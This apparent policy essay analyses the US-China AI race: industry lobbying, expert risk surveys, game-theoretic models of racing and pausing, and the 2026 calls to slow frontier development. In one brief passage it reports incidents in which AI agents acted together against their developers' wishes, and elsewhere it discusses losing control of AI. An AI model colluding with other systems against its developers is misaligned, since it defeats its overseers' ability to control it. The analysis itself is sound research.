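| 2024 | A campaign that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for | Said a California bill would let China take the lead in AI | Defeat of a bill that required safety tests |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | Told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war" | Support for a five-point plan |
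| 2025 | OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

Some of the companies that invoked China also sold to the military. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The industry could also gain influence through donations. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

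The record shows that companies used the China argument for years to support requests on matters as different as military contracts and copyright. The evidence that the argument changed policy is weaker. The Pentagon might have increased its AI spending even without lobbying, and looking only at companies that cited China leaves out lobbying that didn't mention it. American defence circles became alarmed at China's national AI plan in 2017, and companies then used that fear rather than inventing it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

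Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the chip controls and has close links with Anthropic.

### Companies on both sides of the chip controls

Nvidia and Anthropic both say that America must win, but they ask for opposite policies. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese AI developers, wants tighter controls. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, sided with Nvidia, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to make its own. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how security experts in Washington disagreed and criticized the decision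 to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic urged the United States to secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028. The company wants the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres, to punish the unauthorized use of American models' answers to build copies, and to promote exports of American AI. The first two measures would hold back Anthropic's competitors, and the third would enlarge its market.

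Anthropic also gives a safety reason. If Chinese companies are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports this, since both sides in the model race only if they are fairly evenly matched. But a lead over China would not relieve the pressure that American companies put on one another. The three companies Gan describes race even though they have no foreign rival. A longer lead would make it easier for American companies to slow down, but they would also need a reason to do so.

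The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, questions the paper's urgency. In January 2025 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, but the new paper's date is 2028. Ding also doubts that armies can put new AI to use within weeks, because electricity took decades to transform warfare. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, since tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the government early access to a model that is good at hacking. The rapid progress that METR measured later in 2026 weakens Ding's objection about timing, but not the objection about slow adoption.

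The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that Anthropic's position is incoherent because controls on the release of dangerous models would have to be global, which would require cooperation with China, the country Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

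### Whether a useful claim can also be true

The companies can benefit from warning about China even if the warnings are correct, so their motives can't settle whether they were right. Transformer accepts that some of those who warn of a race are sincere.

US AI companies were right that Chinese companies were close behind, but the evidence that the Chinese state was racing to AGI is much weaker. The state has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. Altman described a Chinese "Manhattan Project" in 2017, but one US official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

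Anthropic's own evidence also weakens the case for speeding up American AI research. The company says Chinese developers stay close behind American ones partly by copying their models. If so, faster progress in the United States speeds up progress in China too. The AI Futures Project concludes that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

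Whether or not it is true, the China argument seems to have persuaded politicians. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favoured regulating AI changed their tone once China came up, according to Responsible Statecraft. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, said his party would not support meaningful regulation of AI because it wanted to preserve American dominance. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI plan, about a race for global dominance, also made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

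But the China argument could also hurt the companies. If AI is vital to national security, the government has a reason to review and license American models, as the Internet Governance Project points out.

In Gan's high-risk case, a rule that bound every company would benefit them all, so companies that believed the risk was that high had a selfish reason to ask for one. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Bueno de Mesquita makes the same point about executives who call for regulation. Some companies have moved toward asking for such a rule. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

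In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and someone who believes that has little reason to want a slower race.

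## What decision-makers believe about the danger and the prize

The acceleration is puzzling only if the people who chose it knew that delay was worth more. To know this, besides believing that AI is dangerous, they would have needed to estimate how much of the danger comes from hurrying and how much the first side to develop advanced AI would gain.

Suppose three officials each think that racing would bring a 10% chance of a catastrophe that does their country 1,000 units of harm, and would raise the country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points. They can still reach different conclusions.

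| Official | Chance of catastrophe without racing | Value of coming first | Expected gain from racing | Expected harm from racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100 | 20 | 50 | Hold back |
| B | 9% | 100 | 20 | 10 | Race |
| C | 5% | 400 | 80 | 50 | Race |

Official B races because the danger would be nearly as great even if B held back, and official C races because the prize is so large. Only official A fits the puzzle of racing despite the value of delay, so a leader's estimate of the danger alone does not show that the leader knew delay was better.

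### Researchers' estimates of the danger

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from the autumn of 2023, just before the acceleration. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Each group of respondents answered one of three versions of a question about extinction.

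| Probability the question asked for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

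The answers are somewhat inconsistent. The median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI of any kind, even though the first risk is part of the second and so cannot be more likely. Perhaps the wording brought a specific danger to mind. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was worded. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted for their own survey took part, which is normal for such a large survey but could have biased the results.

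*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. This may be because learning about the dangers makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Sources can also differ on one person's estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%.

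Some researchers at the leading companies gave much higher figures than the typical survey respondent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Assuming the risk is the same each year, Hubinger's figure is at least 1% a year and Williams's is about 33%, compared with about 0.05% for the survey's median of 5% over a century.

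### How much of the danger comes from speed

Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about falling behind a rival.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
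| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Only about 35% of researchers wanted slower progress, although 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If the groups who answered the two questions were alike, at least 23% saw a danger of that size and still did not want everyone to slow down. Like official B, they may have thought a slowdown would do little to reduce the danger, or they may have expected large benefits from AI.

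But "current speed" meant the speed in 2023. About 62% of the researchers preferred that speed or a slower one, and research then accelerated. If they meant that progress should not speed up, the pace became faster than they thought best.

Going slower might not help much. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, as Bostrom argues, and they may also need those systems' help. In a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. On this view, reaching AGI sooner could make the world more stable.

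Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue the opposite in *Against racing to AGI*. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if stopping after a failed test would put a developer too far behind in the race. And some protections depend on laws and treaties, which legislators and negotiators can't produce much faster with better AI.

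These arguments make it likely that speed adds to the danger, but they don't show by how much. AI can shorten some safety work, but nobody has measured whether it shortens that work as much as it shortens the time available for it. Expecting a 10% risk at any speed would be consistent with every survey result.

### What company heads and the public believe

Several people who run AI companies have said that the danger is grave. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilization in 2017, and in 2023 Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects these statements and also reports that Musk has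 said he joined the race because it would happen even without him.

These statements are hard to interpret because a company head who calls a product dangerously powerful may impress investors or invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford, but may also frighten customers. Altman's statement is better evidence than most of what the speaker believed, because OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time. But none of the three statements compares the danger of developing AI quickly with that of developing it slowly. Musk's explanation also suggests that one person's restraint would change little.

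The American public is worried too, according to polls that Roussel and colleagues cite. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same year, 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. In a 2025 poll from the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and employs two of the paper's authors. People who think superintelligence should be proven safe first may still not want the United States to wait while China continues.

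All these polls are American, so they don't measure Chinese opinion. Public opinion would also influence policy differently in China, where voters can't remove the government.

### What the two governments believe

Estimates of the danger come mostly from researchers, and policymakers rarely give a number. Officials may also discount what they hear. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of the researchers who answered thought that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, so an official who consulted one of them might well be reassured.

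Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have grown more worried. In 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes. These steps show that officials had heard the warnings. But the steps did not slow research, so even a government that thought the danger was very small could have taken them.

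American policy then changed. Rendall and colleagues find that the second Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the right aims. When company heads called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump replied that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, according to the headline of a New York Times article they cite. Taken at face value, his reply means he saw a danger but thought he could control it without slowing down. That would contradict the assumption that he knew delay was worth more.

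There is less evidence about what China's leaders believe. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes this agreement as a possible basis for talks on AGI. It shows that both leaders distrusted AI in one military role, but not that either expected AI to escape human control. Xi has since called for systems to warn of AI's risks and has mentioned loss of control, but that does not mean he thinks it likely.

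Very little is known about what officials in either government privately believe, and their public statements are also meant for the rival government. An American president might avoid admitting to a fear of AI in case China saw a chance to get ahead, and a Chinese leader might express fear in the hope that the Americans would slow down.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Some argue that AGI would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The country could run huge numbers of AI workers to speed up its research and economic growth, then use its technological and economic lead to build military power. If the AI workers also improved AI itself, even a small lead might grow quickly.

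This argument has reached American officials. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to AGI, and the essay was reportedly influential in Washington. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might give the first country to develop it a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). Even that possibility could reasonably persuade a senator that coming second was too dangerous.

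Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the case for racing into four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Controlling AGI while rivals lack it gives a decisive advantage.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Other countries are racing or probably will.

They accept that AGI may be near and that a rival with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. They reject the assumption that others are bound to race, partly because one country's racing can persuade another to start. In 2025 they saw little sign of a race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their models.

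The first country to reach AGI might not gain a decisive advantage. A very advanced AI might easily defeat a country that had only today's AI, but the runner-up would probably have something almost as good. If AI improves in small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The advantage would then depend on the size of the lead, not on who reaches AGI first.

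Large leads are hard to keep. Each advance at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the one before, while followers can learn from the leader's models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A follower could steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, and only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A follower could also sabotage the leader's project.

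Even a large lead in AI would take time to become military power. Armies need great numbers of drones and other weapons, and a better AI can't manufacture them without factories and robots. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a country's nuclear weapons. If a few submarines survived, their missiles could still deter the country leading in AI.

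The best reply is that a short lead may be enough if AI begins to improve itself. If capabilities, by some measure, doubled every month, a leader six months ahead would be 64 times as capable as the follower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This is a good reason to fear the race, but it will not persuade someone who is confident of keeping control.

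### What the objections do to the choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the objections as payoffs. In the usual argument for racing, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the advantage may not be decisive.

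They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing still gives the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a better one if the rival races, so a state that was at all unsure that its rival would hold back should race. If the payoff from racing alone were 2.5 instead of 3, a state should hold back as long as it put the chance of its rival racing below a third. For holding back to be the better choice despite such doubts, the objections have to reduce the prize further or restraint has to bring extra benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that restraint does bring them, because countries that cooperate can share safety research and a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

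Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to value the prize less. To enjoy it, a country must win the race, avoid war and keep control of its AI. If the chances of these were 60%, 90% and 80%, its chance of enjoying the prize would be only 43%. Officials are used to thinking about defeat and war, but loss of control has no precedent, so they are most likely to overlook it. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as was true of viruses before modern medicine.

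A government can also make coming second less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. If such defences work, there is less to gain from coming first.

### Distillation as a test

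Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It lets a follower copy some of the leader's abilities cheaply, which makes it uncertain whether a lead can last. *Against racing to AGI* reports that by 2025 a developer had already been accused of distilling a competitor's model through the ordinary access sold to customers. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models, but this claim does not establish how much they depend on copying.

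The prize looks larger if the Chinese companies depend on distillation, because American companies could then lengthen their lead by blocking it, and coming first by a wide margin would be a realistic goal. If the Chinese companies could keep up anyway, blocking distillation would achieve little and the lead would stay short. One test is whether the gap widens after American companies restrict access.

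In either case, distillation shows that a company that sells access to its best model also gives its rivals a way to copy it. This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection for models on the market. It is weaker evidence about a model that a company uses only for its own research, since rivals can't distil answers they never see. They would have to steal the model or discover the same methods themselves.

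### Simulated decisions

Researchers cannot observe officials' private beliefs, so they have used simulations to see how beliefs affect choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

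The participants' advice depended on their beliefs about the danger and the prize. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who stressed the danger were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage more seriously considered measures that could make a conflict with China more likely.

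The participants' recommendations also depended on how long they thought the government had to act. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. If real officials reason the same way, those who believe AGI is near will leave less time for anyone to object.

Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random in the exercise, so a participant who already distrusted China may have dismissed the danger to justify racing. The participants also knew that no one would die if they were wrong. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in RAND's exercises of this kind, but more runs can't show whether a belief caused the choice to race unless the organizers change one belief at a time.

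RAND's Breakwater game addresses timing more directly. Players represent competitors in the AI race. The designers want to know how beliefs about when AI will advance affect players' willingness to take risks, including attacking a rival's AI projects. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so it is too soon to treat the game as evidence that shorter timelines cause states to race.

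### Whether disagreement alone could explain the acceleration

Disagreement about the danger can produce a race even if nobody fears a rival. If ten developers judge the danger independently and each has a 10% chance of finding it acceptable, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. People who think AI is too dangerous to build also seldom found companies to build it, so those who run AI companies are not a random sample.

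This could explain much of the American government's behaviour. An administration that considered the danger manageable and the prize enormous would naturally have sped up AI. The explanation fits Altman, Amodei and Musk less well, because they called the danger grave and built AI anyway. Their choices make sense only if they also thought their own restraint would change little, wanted the profits, or trusted themselves more than their rivals (Tan's saviour premium).

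Disagreement about the danger also doesn't explain why research accelerated when it did, because experts disagreed long before 2024. Fear of AI doesn't seem to have faded, since the median estimate of the chance of extinction from future AI advances stayed at 5% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A prize that seems 13 years closer is worth more to investors and governments, even if they see the same danger.

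Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress would be best if it changed for everyone. A better survey could put that question to officials and company heads, and also ask what speed they would choose if only their own country or company slowed down. People who want a shared slowdown but would not slow down alone believe that delay is worth more than speed and race because of their rivals, while people who reject even a shared slowdown don't hold that belief.

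Records from inside the two governments would be better evidence still, especially estimates of the danger that officials wrote before they decided on chips, data centres or regulation. If officials thought the danger was low, or that speed did not affect it, that would largely explain why the governments did not choose delay. Disagreement about the danger could not explain their decisions if they expected speed to be very dangerous and approved it anyway.

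## When rivals can slow down together

Someone who thinks speed is very dangerous may still refuse to slow down alone. Economists have worked out when rivals who care only about themselves would slow down together, and how much each would need to know about the other. The idea was tested publicly in September 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slower pace and the US and Chinese governments responded.

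### How dangerous a race has to be

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that each choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as safety research keeps up with the more advanced company's AI. Once that AI gets ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

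A company's profits grow at the rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate, β, as its rival's improves. If both companies race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, which here means moving at the speed of safety research, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. Each company is at least as well off when both pace as when both race if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

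Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as unattractive as the real hazard does. The real hazard may rise as AI gets further ahead of safety. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1. Racing then adds ten percentage points to yearly profit growth, so it is not worthwhile if λ is more than 10% a year.

Both companies may prefer pacing and still race. If a company slows down while its rival races regardless, it loses α for each step it doesn't take. It would lose only α − β if the rival slowed down too. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds

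(1 − g)α,

which is 0.25 if α is 0.5. Above this second cutoff, a company in the lead would slow down even against a rival that always races, because both companies would be safe until the rival caught up.

The table combines these numbers with a discount rate of 30% a year and a hazard that doesn't depend on how far AI is ahead of safety. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's formulas.

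| Yearly hazard | What the companies may do | Longest they would wait for safety to catch up | Longest that progress can stay hidden without ruining pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | none | none |
| 11% | Race or pace | 3 months | 4 months |
| 15% | Race or pace | 12 months | 22 months |
| 20% | Race or pace | 19 months | 55 months |
| 30% | Pace | 28 months | any length |

Between the two cutoffs, the companies are in a coordination game, and neither can reach the better outcome alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a determined rival ends up with 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, because it loses its lead in exchange for a short period of safety.

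Pacing works if the leader waits for its rival to catch up and both then move at the speed of safety research. Each keeps to that speed because it expects going faster to start a permanent race, much as the threat of punishment supports restraint in RAND's repeated game.

How late the companies start slowing down also matters. With a 15% hazard, they would wait for safety to catch up if that took less than about a year, and race otherwise. Waiting is costly, and it is also dangerous because the systems they have already built remain ahead of safety in the meantime. A race can therefore become harder to stop the longer it lasts.

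Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies that pace can then move faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs fall by half. More patient investors also help if the hazard grows over time, because they give more weight to later dangers.

Fudenberg and Koh model companies that maximize profits, and suggest only in a footnote that the results might apply to the United States and China. A state that cares mainly about staying ahead of its rival would have a β almost as large as its α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.45, pacing together is better than racing at any hazard above 2.5%, but racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 25%. Hostile states would then have more reason than companies to want a joint slowdown, but would be just as likely to get stuck in a race.

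### What rivals know about each other

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of their progress late. When Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model, a company can break the agreed pace without its rival noticing at first. By the time the rival responds, the company has a lasting lead. With an 11% hazard, pacing is no longer possible if progress stays hidden for more than about four months. Racing is always possible when progress is hidden, no matter how dangerous it is. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models would shorten the delay.

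States can hide whole AI projects, so *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends making agreements against secrecy early, before either side has a hidden programme to protect.

But openness can also make a race more dangerous, as *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found. In its model, two states each decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning, and the winner deploys the technology. If they know each other's capabilities, they may feel less pressure to give up safety when they are far apart, but cut corners when they are close.

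Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is. Suppose the state with even the slightest edge always wins, and each state minds losing almost as much as it minds a disaster. A leader takes full precautions if its edge reaches a certain size. With half that edge, it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and with a tenth of it, a 90% chance. Public knowledge is then more dangerous than secrecy, but it is safer if luck plays a larger part in who wins.

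The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can cause harm. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about production. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four. The space race shows the opposite problem, in which learning about a rival's progress speeds up the race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Sputnik revealed how close the race was, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, succeeding within four months.

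If a small lead in AI is decisive, public rankings showing American and Chinese models close together may have encouraged both countries to hurry.

The two papers seem to give opposite advice about openness because their players face different choices. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the states choose once, so information can only affect how hard they race. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the companies can respond to each other, so information also discourages cheating. Telling a rival how close it is may therefore be harmful when there is no agreement, but letting it check that others are keeping to an agreed limit makes the agreement possible.

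A leader can also offer its rival benefits for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes pacts in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Depending on how far apart they are, both states can prefer to keep such a pact without outside enforcement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members similarly give up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. With its chip controls, by contrast, the United States withholds technology from China without asking for restraint.

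### How long a verified pause could last

An agreement between countries needs more than inspections, because if one country cheats, the other must find out early enough to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculated how this response time changes during a pause.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader could therefore pause alone for 12 months without being overtaken. In this example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29% if the leader pauses alone and 27% if both pause. But a joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7%.

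These figures assume that when one country finishes, the danger from the other's project also ends. If the slower country's project stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

The follower might also cheat. Suppose that a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1, and successful cheating 3.2. A cheat that the other country discovers in time leads to a race. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability p of discovery satisfies

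3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5,

which means a p of at least about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But they have to catch it before the cheating country overtakes the other, and the time they have keeps shrinking. Both countries go on adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later advances faster.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average detection time that deters cheating |
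|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more. In the example, the countries are willing to pay for an average detection time of 18 months but not for a shorter one, so the agreement lasts just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months. If the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the agreement lasts only 11 months.

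Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so these dates are only illustrative. But the example shows that a pause can become harder to sustain even if neither country breaks it. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's reasoning, they would need either much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips to stop the follower's catch-up time from shrinking.

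The agreement is also more fragile when the countries are evenly matched. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. In Gan's model, four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, so China, with a fifth of the United States' computing power, would do its own research at about 45% of the American speed. In the closest case that Gan calculated, 42%, a cheating follower would need only 7.6 months to catch up at the start of the agreement, and the agreement would last two and a half months. If a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the agreement could not begin unless monitoring were cheaper.

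Extreme danger can also undermine the agreement, because if the rival cheats, the leader may prefer to keep waiting rather than join a race that would probably kill everyone. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk, the leader's threat to restart is not credible until about six months in, when safety research has made a race less deadly. The agreement then holds only until the tenth month. But in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, greater danger always favours pacing.

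Gan counts cheating as successful once the follower's systems pass the leader's paused ones. But in the main example, the leader would still reach the final stage first after the pause ended. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating, and the agreement would be easier to keep. Gan leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets.

### Calls to slow down before September 2026

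In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it but started a new AI company the same year. No leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Neither document set up a way to check whether anyone complied.

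In July 2026, after a security incident during tests at OpenAI, employees of the leading companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. More than 1,000 people signed it at first, and the number later reached 1,386. Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they wanted the option to slow down, but weren't asking anyone to do so yet. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

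Amodei was among the signers. Altman did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

### September 2026

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. The essay gives two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and recent incidents showed that AI agents could act together against their developers' wishes. Amodei proposed three steps:

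- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did, but it did not commit to slowing down unilaterally. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination needed for pacing would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on.

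Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said they supported the proposal, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators and said companies did not need to wait for new laws. Sacks objected that nothing was stopping the companies from slowing down, and that they were using the danger to get the regulations they wanted. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were causing a race to the bottom, but did not want the industry to police itself, especially not under the leading company.

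Fudenberg and Koh's model offers an answer to Sacks. Between the two cutoffs, a company can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still lose by slowing down alone. But the model also requires the leader to let its rival catch up before both can pace. Amodei, however, promised that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A follower would have much less reason to accept pacing on those terms.

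The American government's response was mostly hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said no. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they built, but also thought it was important to stay ahead of China.

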